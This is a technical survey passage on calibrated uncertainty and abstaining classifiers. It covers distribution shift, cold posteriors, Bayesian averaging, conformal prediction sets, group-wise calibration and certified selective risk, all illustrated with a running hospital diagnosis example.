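Hoarau agrees, and proves, that bias can't appear in the spread of a model that meets the stricter criterion of epistemic calibration. But Hoarau concludes that such a model can still be trusted locally, whereas *Position* says that epistemic uncertainty can't be fully estimated overall. These conclusions are compatible because a model that meets the criterion has passed a check against real outcomes, which the spread alone doesn't provide.

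### Calibration on altered images

The benchmark tested errors and regret only on images like those in training. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) had tested models on images that were blurred, darkened or otherwise altered in 16 ways, at five strengths each. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, accuracy and calibration worsened as the changes got stronger. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on unaltered images but much worse calibration on altered ones.

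Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate and, under strong changes, the best calibrated. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Dropout tended to do better than temperature scaling. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong changes, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come from its size alone.

Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary images of handwritten digits, but it was confidently wrong much less often when the images were rotated. An abstaining classifier could benefit from that even if its overall accuracy were lower.

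Rabanser and Papernot later measured the effect on abstention directly. Selective classifiers fell further below the ideal curve as the changes grew stronger, and they also fell further below it on cancer images from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that networks predicted better with a deliberately overconfident posterior, made by raising the whole posterior, prior included, to the power 1/T. At T = 0.1, each training example counts as ten. SafeBayes tempers in the opposite direction, giving the data less weight.

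On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior, at temperature T = 1, predicted worse than a single network with standard training. Accuracy, log loss and calibration all improved clearly below T = 0.1, and the posterior average beat the single network even at T = 0.0001. On film reviews, the best values of T were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Either source of error could be responsible, so Wenzel and colleagues tried to separate them. They generated data from the model and its prior, which made the model correct by construction. On small networks, their fast sampling method then agreed closely with a more precise one, and both predicted best at T = 1, so the effect disappeared. This suggests that the prior or the noise model causes the effect, although sampling could still fail on the larger networks where they had found it.

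Later work found evidence for both explanations:

- *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used the more precise sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on large networks. On CIFAR-10, without cooling, the Bayesian average beat a single network by more than five percentage points. This experiment left out data augmentation, the use of altered copies of training images, which doesn't fit easily into a Bayesian model.
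- *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2022 arguing that the effect depends on the network's architecture, and that data augmentation doesn't remove it for all models.
- *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also helped a Bayesian method for learning to play simple video games, and looks for the cause in misspecified priors.
- *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that when the exact posterior is Gaussian, a suitably cooled approximation with independent weights can reproduce its predictions. Here cooling corrects the approximation, and the model may be perfectly correct.

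An improvement from cooling therefore doesn't show by itself that the model is wrong.

### When better inference makes things worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the near-exact posterior that had won by five points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was only 44% accurate on heavily pixelated ones, against 69% for a single network. A poor approximation does not explain this failure, because the sampling was as precise as anyone could make it. Nor does a limited model class, because the class included the single network, which did better.

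The cause was weights that the training data did not constrain. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is encoded as zero. The weights attached to them never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior, however large the training set. If noise lights up those pixels in a test image, the sampled networks multiply the pixel values by random weights and pass the result to later layers. Standard training pulls unused weights to zero, so the noise does not affect the single network's prediction. More generally, the problem can arise whenever some inputs are a fixed linear combination of others in the training data.

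Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average. Izmailov and colleagues had more success with priors that keep weights small in directions in which the training data do not vary.

They measured accuracy with every image accepted, so the results don't show whether the Bayesian average would have abstained on its mistakes. A simple example suggests that it sometimes would. Suppose a hospital's logistic regression gives a patient a 95% chance of bacterial infection. One laboratory test was always zero in the training data, so its weight keeps its standard normal prior. At a new clinic, the test reads 4. A single model with that weight set to zero still gives 95% and diagnoses the patient, while the Bayesian average drops to about 75% and, at c = 0.2, refers the patient. The referral is sensible if the test might matter, but wasteful if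 it doesn't. The unknown weight lowers the confidence here without changing the most probable label, but in a deep network the random values also pass through later layers and can change the label.

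## Conformal prediction as a reject option, with and without a Bayesian model

The Bayesian rules described so far use a model to calculate the probability of error, whereas conformal prediction bases its error rate on the ranks of past cases. Conformal prediction can use the same model, but only to measure how badly a label fits an input, and its guarantee holds however poor that measure is.

A conformal predictor outputs a prediction set, which contains every label it can't rule out. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At a confidence level of 90%, the set contains only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. At 95% it also contains cholecystitis, and at 99% it contains five of the nine diagnoses. A doctor who makes a diagnosis only when the set has one label would diagnose this patient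 at 90% but refer them at 95%.

### The rank argument

A nonconformity score measures how poorly a label fits an input. One common score is one minus the probability that a model gives the label. Suppose a hospital has trained a model and has 19 more patients, called calibration patients, whose infections it knows. The hospital computes the score of each calibration patient's true label.

For a new patient, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a bacterial infection, so "bacterial" scores 0.1 and "viral" scores 0.9. The hospital measures how unusual each label's score would be by computing a p-value, which is the fraction of all 20 patients, including the new one, with scores at least that large. If 12 calibration patients score at least 0.1, the p-value of "bacterial" is 13/20, or 65%. If no calibration patient scores 0.9 or more, the p-value of "viral" is 1/20, or 5%. The prediction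 set contains the labels with p-values above a chosen ε, so at ε = 5% it contains only "bacterial".

With n calibration scores α₁, …, αₙ, the general definitions are

$$p_y=\frac{1+\big|\{i\le n:\ \alpha_i\ge\alpha(x,y)\}\big|}{n+1},\qquad \Gamma^{\varepsilon}(x)=\{y:\ p_y>\varepsilon\}.$$

The set misses the true label only if that label's p-value is at most ε. To bound the chance of a miss, let k be the largest whole number that doesn't exceed ε(n + 1). A miss requires the new patient's score to be so large that at most k of the n + 1 scores, including itself, are as large or larger. In any list of n + 1 numbers, at most k can have this property. If the patients are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be in any position on the list, so

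$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\notin\Gamma^{\varepsilon}(X_{n+1})\big)\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

Coverage is therefore at least 1 − ε. The proof requires only that the score treat all n + 1 patients alike, so the guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The hospital keeps the calibration patients out of the training data because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise coverage above this bound, but breaking them at random makes it exactly 1 − ε.

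Statisticians call this version split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration. For each candidate label, it adds the new patient with that label to the data, refits the model and uses it to score everyone. The same proof applies if the order of the patients doesn't affect the fit, but the hospital has to refit the model for every candidate label for each new patient.

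The probability in the proof is taken over the random draw of both the calibration patients and the new one. Gammerman and Vovk call it unconditional, and admit that drawing a new data set for each test case is artificial. They prove a stronger result for the on-line setting, where the true label arrives after each prediction and joins the data. With random tie-breaking, each prediction misses independently with probability exactly ε, so the miss rate converges to ε.

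### Accepting one-label sets

With two possible labels, the prediction set contains none, one or both. *Classification with Reject Option* uses this to build a classifier that predicts when the set has one label and abstains otherwise. The paper treats a two-label set as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection, because an empty set means that no label makes the case look normal.

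Gammerman and Vovk give an example of such a case with ten labels, a badly written 6 from a dataset of postal digits. Its p-value is 1.43% for the label 4 and at most 1.07% for any other label. At ε = 2% the prediction set is empty, so the classifier abstains. At ε = 1.2% the prediction set contains only the label 4, so the classifier misclassifies the digit.

Whether an empty set signals novelty depends on the score. With two labels and a model's probability as the score, the set contains every label whose probability is at least a cutoff set from the calibration data. If the cutoff is 0.2, a patient with a 0.9 probability of bacterial infection gets one label and a patient at 0.7 gets both. If the cutoff is 0.8, the first patient still gets one label and the second gets an empty set, which here reflects ambiguity rather than novelty. With either cutoff, the hospital accepts the patients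 whose top label has a probability of about 0.8 or more. Conformal calibration has moved the threshold on the model's confidence without changing how the model ranks patients.

A score based on distance to earlier cases detects novel cases better, but it can separate the labels poorly. *Classification with Reject Option* tests such a score on data about 1,055 chemicals, using the distance to the nearest example with the same label. At the best choice of ε, only about 40% of the sets contained exactly one label, so the classifier had to abstain on at least 60% of cases.

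### The error rate among accepted cases

Even with a 95% coverage guarantee, more than 5% of the accepted labels can be wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 600 get one label and 400 get both. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all of the expected 50 errors are among the 600 accepted patients, which is an error rate of 8.3%.

Empty sets change the calculation because they always miss. If coverage is exactly 1 − ε, then

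$$\varepsilon=P(\text{empty})\cdot1+P(\text{one label})\cdot P(\text{error}\mid\text{one label})+P(\text{two labels})\cdot0,$$

$$\text{so}\quad P(\text{error}\mid\text{one label})=\frac{\varepsilon-P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

| ε | Empty sets | One-label sets | Two-label sets | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 5% | 3% | 90% | 7% | 2.2% |

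The difference can be large on real data. *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) tested conformal classifiers on ten two-label data sets. On German credit records, a random forest's prediction sets at ε = 5% missed the true label 5.1% of the time, in line with the guarantee, but contained 1.73 labels on average. If no sets were empty, 27% had one label, and about 19% of those labels were wrong. Without abstaining, the forest was wrong 34% of the time.

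*Classification with Reject Option* estimates the selective risk from n new patients as (nε − e)/s, where e is the number of empty sets and s the number of one-label sets. A hospital can calculate this before it learns any of the new patients' infections. The estimate is noisy when ε is large, because many sets are then empty and few patients remain. It also assumes that coverage is exactly 1 − ε, so it is too high if ties raise the coverage. If the new patients aren't exchangeable with the calibration patients, the estimate can be badly wrong without any warning.

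Johansson and colleagues use a closely related rule. For each patient, the classifier picks the label with the largest p-value, and its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. If m of n patients have a confidence of at least λ, the expected number of errors among them is n(1 − λ). This is an upper limit if some sets are empty at that level, because an empty set counts as a miss even when the label with the largest p-value is right. With 1,000 patients, λ = 95% and 600 accepted, the estimated error rate is again 50/600. In 100 random splits of each data set, these estimates were close to the actual accuracy at every rejection rate. On the credit data and a second set, uncalibrated probabilities overestimated accuracy throughout. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores, did reasonably well but overestimated accuracy on the second set at high rejection rates.

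These error rates are averages over calibration sets, and a hospital that calibrates only once might have a miss rate above ε. To allow for this, *Classification with Reject Option* subtracts a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from ε, where n is the number of calibration patients. The true miss rate is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 calibration patients and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a hospital that wants at most 10% misses has to run the method at 6.1%. If 1% of the prediction sets are empty and 55% have one label, the selective risk is at most (10 − 1)/55, or 16%. The paper's printed formula uses 6.1% instead of 10%, which would give 9%, but its derivation supports only the 16% bound. Other methods certify the selective risk directly instead of deriving it from coverage.

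The rejection cost c is different from both ε and the selective risk, so a hospital that wants to minimise its average loss still has to tune ε on labelled data.

### Individual patients and groups

The coverage guarantee is marginal, so, like average calibration, it can hide a high error rate in one group. In the earlier hospital example, the true error rates are 2% in region A and 42% in region B, but the one-coin model gives 10% for both. If this model supplies the score, the classifier's label scores 0.1 for every patient and the other label scores 0.9. The classifier mislabeled one calibration patient in ten, so the other label's p-value is about 10% for everyone. At ε = 15%, the hospital rules out that label and accepts the classifier's label for every patient. The prediction sets contain the true label for 90% of patients, more than the guaranteed 85%, but for only 58% of those in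 region B.

A guarantee of 95% coverage for each individual input would be preferable, but without assumptions about the distribution, it forces the hospital to refer nearly everyone. For example, the input might be a marker level measured so finely that no two patients share a value. For a new patient at 3.70, we can choose a band around that value so narrow that the calibration data almost certainly contain nobody in it. Two distributions could then be identical outside the band, while every infection inside it is viral under one and bacterial under the other.

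Unless a calibration patient falls inside the band, which is very unlikely, the calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method has the same chance of producing any given set. The set must contain "viral" with probability at least 95% to be right in the first world, and "bacterial" with probability at least 95% to be right in the second, so it contains both with probability at least about 90%. The same argument applies at every other marker level, so the hospital would refer about nine patients in ten, including those whose infection is obvious. It could rule out such bands by assuming that the infection rate changes smoothly with the marker level, but then the guarantee would depend on that assumption.

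Guarantees for groups are more practical. The hospital chooses groups in advance and compares each new patient only with calibration patients from the same group. The rank argument then applies within each group and only requires patients to be exchangeable with others in their own group. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction.

In the hospital, calibrating by region works even with the one-coin model. The other label's p-value becomes about 2% in region A and 42% in region B. At ε = 5%, the hospital accepts everyone in A and refers everyone in B, as Chow's rule would with the true error rates and c = 0.15. The improvement comes entirely from the grouping, since the model hasn't changed.

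Even group-wise coverage doesn't control the selective risk in each group. If the hospital broke ties at random to make coverage exactly 95% in both regions, it would accept 12% of the patients in region B. By the error formula, about 42% of those patients' labels would be wrong (5% divided by 12%).

Each group also needs enough calibration patients. With n of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so at ε = 5% the method can never rule out a label in a group with fewer than 19, and the hospital refers everyone in that group. A record with 30 yes-or-no items has more than a billion possible combinations, so the hospital has to choose a few coarse groups and may not choose the ones that matter.

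*Classification with Reject Option* adds that the estimate of selective risk also works for groups based on recorded features, such as age or sex, because the hospital can count the empty and one-label sets in each group. It doesn't work for groups based on the true label, because a doctor who gets an empty set doesn't know whether the patient's infection is bacterial or viral.

### The same model with and without conformal calibration

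Gammerman and Vovk compared Bayesian and conformal prediction on artificial data, where they could make the Bayesian assumptions exactly right or wrong. Each input had five features, spread evenly between −10 and 10. The quantity to predict was a weighted sum of the features plus standard normal noise. They drew ten sets of weights from a standard normal distribution and generated 100 training and 100 test examples for each set.

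The Bayesian predictor was given the form of the model and the noise level, and it computed its intervals from the exact predictive distribution. The conformal predictor ranked the residuals from ridge regression, which gives the best fit under the same model and prior. When the prior was right, both methods had the nominal coverage and their intervals were about equally wide.

Gammerman and Vovk then gave both methods a prior under which the weights were typically 1% of their real size. The Bayesian 90% intervals hardly changed in width but contained only about 15% of the labels. The conformal intervals kept their coverage and became much wider, which would have alerted a user to the problem.

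A rough calculation explains the 15%. With 100 examples, the wrong prior shrinks the fitted weights to about a quarter of their true size, so a typical prediction is off by about 10 instead of 1. The Bayesian interval is still based on a noise standard deviation of 1, so it extends about 1.65 on either side of the fitted value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10, that interval covers around 13% of them. An interval that covers 90% has to extend about 16 on either side.

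This regression experiment had no reject option. It tested a wrong prior within a correct model class, since the data came from a linear model with noise of 1. More data would therefore have corrected the Bayesian intervals. By the same rough calculation, they would have contained about 89% of labels after 15,000 training examples.

Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, found a similar effect of a wrong prior in the records of 442 diabetes patients. When the prior made the model underestimate the noise, the Bayesian 80% intervals contained 56% of the outcomes, while conformal intervals from the same model contained 81%.

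They also tested a wrong model class. They simulated five groups with different noise levels and ten training points each, then fitted a model with a separate line for each group but the same noise level for all. The table shows results for 80% intervals, averaged over 50 repetitions, with the conformal method calibrated within each group.

| Group | True noise (s.d.) | Bayesian coverage | Conformal coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal width |
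|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 83% | 79% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 52% | 81% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 97% | 82% | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 100% | 84% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 83% | 80% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| All | | 83% | 81% | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The Bayesian intervals' coverage looks fine on average, but they miss almost half the labels in group 2. As in the hospital case, the remedy was to calibrate by group, which Fong and Holmes could do because they knew the groups. Pooled calibration with the same score would have given every group intervals of nearly the same width, and coverage in group 2 would still have been poor.

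### A Bayesian model as the score

Conformal prediction is valid with any score, so a Bayesian can score each label by how improbable it is under the posterior predictive distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends this as a way to use prior information without depending on it for coverage. In the split version, the hospital computes the posterior from the training patients and then calibrates as usual.

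Fong and Holmes made the full version practical. In principle, it needs a new posterior for every new patient and candidate label. They draw parameter values θ₁, …, θ_T from the ordinary posterior once and then reweight them as if the new patient had joined the data with label y:

$$w_t=\frac{p(y\mid x_{n+1},\theta_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}p(y\mid x_{n+1},\theta_s)}.$$

Suppose two posterior draws give the new patient a 0.9 and a 0.3 probability of bacterial infection. Trying the label "bacterial" changes the draws' weights from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. The hospital then uses the reweighted average to score all the patients, including the new one. With two possible labels, it needs only two reweightings per patient. On the diabetes data, drawing from the posterior took about 22 seconds and the conformal step took less than one.

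The rank argument applies because the posterior doesn't depend on the order in which the likelihoods are multiplied. A prior on the model's tuning constants helps preserve this symmetry. The proof would fail if a statistician tuned a non-Bayesian model on the earlier patients alone and then ran full conformal prediction with the new patient included.

The shortcut's approximation error can weaken the guarantee, especially if a single new case would change the posterior a lot. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the shortcut fails for some models, such as Gaussian processes without noise. Leaving out one example at a time can work for these models, but it requires many more sets of weights. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (2026) proposes a "tournament correction" to give approximations to full conformal prediction a distribution-free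 guarantee.

The argument for using a Bayesian score is that it makes the sets small. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, proved that using the posterior predictive density as the conformity score gives the smallest prediction regions, averaged over the analyst's own prior, of any nonparametric method with the same constant coverage. If the prior is inaccurate, coverage stays the same but the regions may be larger than necessary.

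So calibration provides the validity, and the Bayesian model affects the size of the sets and the order in which the classifier abstains. The hospital shows how much the second part matters. The two-rate model, which learned a separate error rate for each region, gives a useful ranking even with pooled calibration. At ε = 5%:

| Model behind the score | Calibration | Other label's p-value, region A | Other label's p-value, region B | Decision |
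|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin | pooled | 10% | 10% | refer everyone |
| One-coin | by region | 2% | 42% | accept A, refer B |
| Two-rate | pooled | 1.6% | 10% | accept A, refer B |

All three rows satisfy the coverage guarantee, but the first hospital gets no diagnoses. If it broke ties at random, it would accept a random half of its patients, and 10% of those labels would be wrong, the same error rate as if it had accepted everyone.

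Keeping sets small is a slightly different goal from abstaining well. With two labels, an empty set lowers the average size but leads to a referral, just as a two-label set does. In Fong and Holmes's results on 569 breast tumours, for example, conformal sets with a target of 80% contained the right label 81% of the time and had 0.81 labels on average. About 19% must therefore have been empty, and these account for nearly all the misses.

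The Bayesian sets in that comparison were the smallest with a predictive probability of at least 80%, so they can't be empty. They contained the right label 99% of the time and had 1.06 labels on average. Fong and Holmes count this as over-coverage, which conformal calibration corrects. But accepting a one-label Bayesian set is Chow's rule at c = 0.2. A hospital that accepted only one-label Bayesian sets would refer 6% of patients and misclassify 1.1% of the rest, for a loss of about 0.02 per patient. With the conformal sets, it would refer 19% and misclassify fewer than 0.5% of the rest, for a loss of about 0.04. The model was good here, and a target of 80% coverage was too low for such easy data. A smaller ε would have removed the empty conformal sets.

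A hospital that doesn't know which model to use could average several. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, weight each model's conformal scores by its posterior probability. The weighted average is the posterior predictive density of one larger Bayesian model, so the coverage guarantee still holds. If the true model is among the candidates, the prediction sets' average size converges to the optimum. If it isn't, the weight eventually goes to the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

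This is the same concentration that ruined the one-coin posterior, but here it can't damage coverage. It can still produce a poor score, because the closest candidate may not give the smallest sets or the best ranking. In a simulation where none of the eleven candidates was correct, the averaged method gave shorter intervals than any single candidate with the same calibration. On small samples of Californian house prices, it did as well as the best of four models once it had 150 data points. These experiments were all regressions, so they don't show how much averaging would help an abstaining classifier.

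### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Bayesian reasoning can also replace the guarantee itself. In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) sought a statement about the calibration set the user has, rather than an average over hypothetical ones. Bayesian quadrature estimates an integral by treating the unknown function as random and updating on its measured values.

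The integral in question is the expected loss, which equals the area under the loss's quantile curve. This curve gives, for every fraction t, the loss that a fraction t of cases do not exceed. The calibration losses are points on the curve, but nobody knows at which values of t. For independent draws from any continuous distribution, the n + 1 gaps between these values follow a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the interval from 0 to 1 equally likely. Between two known points, the curve can't rise above the next observed loss. After the last point, it can't exceed the largest possible loss, B. The expected loss is therefore no worse than

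$$L^{+}=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}U_i\,\ell_{(i)},\qquad (U_1,\dots,U_{n+1})\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1),\qquad \ell_{(n+1)}=B,$$

where the observed losses run from smallest to largest. This worst case covers every prior consistent with the data, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

For prediction sets, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Choosing the smallest threshold at which the mean of L⁺ is at most ε is exactly split conformal prediction. But even when its mean is at most ε, L⁺ can have a considerable chance of exceeding ε. With 99 calibration patients and ε = 5%, split conformal prediction uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold. The mean of L⁺ is then 5%, but there is a 44% chance that L⁺ exceeds 5%. To bring this chance below 5%, the hospital has to use the 98th smallest score. With 1,000 calibration patients and a target of 10%, the same approach would give L⁺ a mean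 of about 8.5%, which is much less conservative than the 6.1% required by the margin in *Classification with Reject Option*.

Snell and Griffiths tested their method on MS-COCO, a set of photographs that each contain several kinds of object. The loss was the share of objects missed. They compared the method with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to such losses. Over 10,000 random splits, conformal risk control exceeded the target loss 44% of the time. The new method, set to allow this 5% of the time, exceeded the target 5.1% of the time. Its prediction sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.04 labels instead of 2.93. The guarantee assumes independent data from one distribution and a known upper limit on the loss. It still averages over patients, so the one-coin hospital would learn nothing from it about region B.

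*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) combines this bound with a Bayesian score. The method chooses the threshold that gives the smallest prediction sets on average while meeting a coverage target with high probability over calibration sets. In classification, raising the threshold can only add labels, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that meets the target. Snell and Griffiths's method picks the same threshold, and the two gave identical results on an image task with 200 classes. For an abstaining classifier, the Bayesian model therefore affects the result only through the score.

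Wu and colleagues also repeated the diabetes experiment with the prior that made the noise too small. The Bayesian 80% intervals contained 49% of the outcomes, while their calibrated intervals contained 80.0% on average. This confirms that calibration makes up for a bad prior, but not the stronger guarantee, which requires at least 80% coverage in at least 80% of calibration sets. With 77 calibration patients, thresholds that met this requirement would average about 84% coverage. Wu and colleagues describe the image task as a test under distribution shift, but the calibration and test images came from the same collection, so exchangeability held there too.

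## Certifying the error rate among accepted cases

Conformal prediction limits how often prediction sets miss the true diagnosis, which controls the error rate among accepted patients (the selective risk) only indirectly. A hospital that wants at most 5% of accepted diagnoses to be wrong can also test for this directly. It runs a trained classifier, with any confidence score, on labelled patients not used in training and looks for a threshold above which the error rate is demonstrably low enough. It can then state that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the labelled patients, the selective risk at that threshold is at most 5%.

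### An exact bound at one threshold

Suppose the hospital has fixed the threshold in advance, and the classifier accepts n labelled patients and mislabels k of them. If the patients are independent draws from one distribution, k follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound b on the selective risk is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

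With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so certifying a target α takes at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) accepted patients. At δ = 5%, that is 59 patients for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. For the 5% target, one error raises the requirement to 93 patients, and five errors raise it to 208. With 15 errors in 500 accepted patients, the observed rate is 3% and the upper bound is about 4.6%.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that no tighter numerical bound exists in this setting and that simpler formulas are somewhat less precise. The difference can be large when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, gives an upper bound of 8.5% for 15 errors in 500, and needs 600 patients without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%.

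Certification is likely only if the true error rate is well below the target. With 500 accepted patients, the hospital can certify an error rate of at most 5% if it sees at most 16 errors. A classifier with a true rate of 2% passes about 97% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4% passes about 22% of the time, although it also meets the target.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that the exact bound equals a Bayesian posterior bound under a prior that in effect adds one imaginary error to the data. A uniform prior also adds an imaginary success, so it would certify a 5% error rate after 58 error-free patients instead of 59. Although the two calculations are almost identical, only the exact bound guarantees a failure rate of at most δ whatever the true error rate is.

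### Searching many thresholds

A hospital doesn't know in advance which threshold will work, and the more it tries, the more likely it is that one with too high a risk will pass by luck. If it tested 20 unrelated thresholds, all with a true risk just above the target, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 64%. Real thresholds accept overlapping groups of patients, so the chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

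Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tests with a binary search. The search sorts the m labelled patients by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound there is below the target, it moves to a lower threshold, which accepts more patients. Otherwise it moves to a higher one. The search takes about log₂ m steps, or ten for 1,000 patients, and divides δ by the number of steps, so the chance that any of the bounds is wrong should be at most δ.

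The published proof treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one after seeing the same labels. This leaves a gap in the proof unless the true selective risk always rises with the acceptance rate. If it does, a search that wrongly rejects a safe threshold then visits only stricter ones, which are also safe. A false certificate can therefore arise only on the single path that an error-free search would take.

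Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the search as a problem of testing many hypotheses. For each threshold on a fixed list, the null hypothesis is that the selective risk exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n accepted patients if the risk were exactly α, and a small p-value certifies the threshold. They describe two main ways to handle the multiple tests:

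- The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds.
- Fixed-sequence testing starts at the strictest threshold, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

The second method needs no correction because a false certificate requires the first unsafe threshold on the list to pass. That is one particular threshold, fixed before anyone saw the labels, and it passes with probability at most δ. For 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the methods compare as follows:

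| Search | Level of each test | Error-free patients to certify 5% | Error-free patients to certify 1% | Bound for 15 errors in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 5% | 59 | 299 | 4.6% |
| Binary search | 0.5% | 104 | 528 | 5.6% |
| Bonferroni | 0.005% | 194 | 986 | 7.1% |

Fixed-sequence testing can stop at the start of the list, where a very strict threshold might accept only ten patients, too few to certify anything. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% target and δ = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images.

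Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.1% in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a network that was right on 93.5% of images could accept 79% of them with a certified error rate of 1%. On separate test images, it was wrong on 0.9% of those it accepted. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a stronger network accepted 49% of images at a 5% target and was wrong on 4.7% of those.

### Why selective risk can rise with the threshold

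A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the selective risk. Suppose 1,000 labelled patients have confidence scores above 0.9, and 100 of them score above 0.99. The classifier mislabels 10 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the error rate from 2.8% to 10%, because it removes 882 correct labels and only 18 errors. A wrong model can easily produce this pattern if it is most confident about patients unlike any in its training data.

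With a 5% target, fixed-sequence testing would fail to certify 0.99, the first threshold it tests, and stop, so the hospital would refer everyone. Testing both thresholds with a Bonferroni correction would certify 0.9, with an upper bound of about 4.0% on the error rate. The guarantee holds whatever the order of the tests, but the order affects how many patients the hospital can accept.

Simpler methods depend on a loss that moves in only one direction. In conformal prediction, adding labels to a set can never cause a miss, so a threshold that errs towards larger sets is always safe. Selective risk has no such safe direction. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the requirement as a condition on an average loss per patient:

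$$\ell=\mathbf 1\{\text{accepted and wrong}\}-\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{\text{accepted}\}+\alpha,\qquad \mathbb E[\ell]\le\alpha.$$

If the classifier accepts any patients, this condition is equivalent to a selective risk of at most α. Accepting one more patient lowers the loss by α if the label is right and raises it by 1 − α if the label is wrong. At α = 5%, each error cancels 19 correct labels. As the threshold falls, the loss can cross the limit several times, and the hospital may pick a crossing that exists only in its own sample.

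In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give an exact counterexample to the guarantee claimed for an earlier method. That method takes the lowest threshold at which the observed errors satisfy this condition with a small safety margin. With 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, its error rate among accepted cases, averaged over calibration sets, is 20.8%.

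The hospital could avoid the difficulty by limiting the share of *all* patients who receive a wrong diagnosis, since this share never increases as the threshold rises. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that this share differs from the error rate among accepted cases. For example, the one-coin hospital could meet a 5% limit on the share by diagnosing a random half of its patients, without making those diagnoses any more accurate.

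### The two regions under certification

Suppose the two-region hospital has 1,000 labelled patients and wants to certify a 5% error rate at δ = 5%. Region A has 800 of these patients, 16 with wrong labels, and region B has 200, 84 with wrong labels.

| Score | Candidate rule | Errors among accepted | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | accept all | 100 of 1,000 | 11.7% | fails |
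| Separates the regions | accept A | 16 of 800 | 3.0% | passes |
| Separates the regions | accept all | 100 of 1,000 | 11.7% | fails |

With the same classifier and certification procedure, the hospital must refer every patient if it uses the first score. If it uses the second, it accepts 80% of patients, and 2% of those patients' labels are wrong. Certification protects the hospital against a false claim about its error rate, but it can't improve a useless score.

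More labelled data wouldn't help the first hospital, but the second needs enough of it to certify a 5% error rate. If the second hospital had only 100 labelled patients, about 80 would be from region A, and the classifier would have to get all 80 right. That would happen about one time in five.

In practice, some confidence scores separate correct answers from errors much better than others. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured the error rates of two language models at several acceptance rates. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%. The same selection lowered Jais's error rate on Arabic questions only from 69% to 54%. No certification procedure could therefore set a threshold for Jais that accepts 20% of those questions with a 10% error rate.

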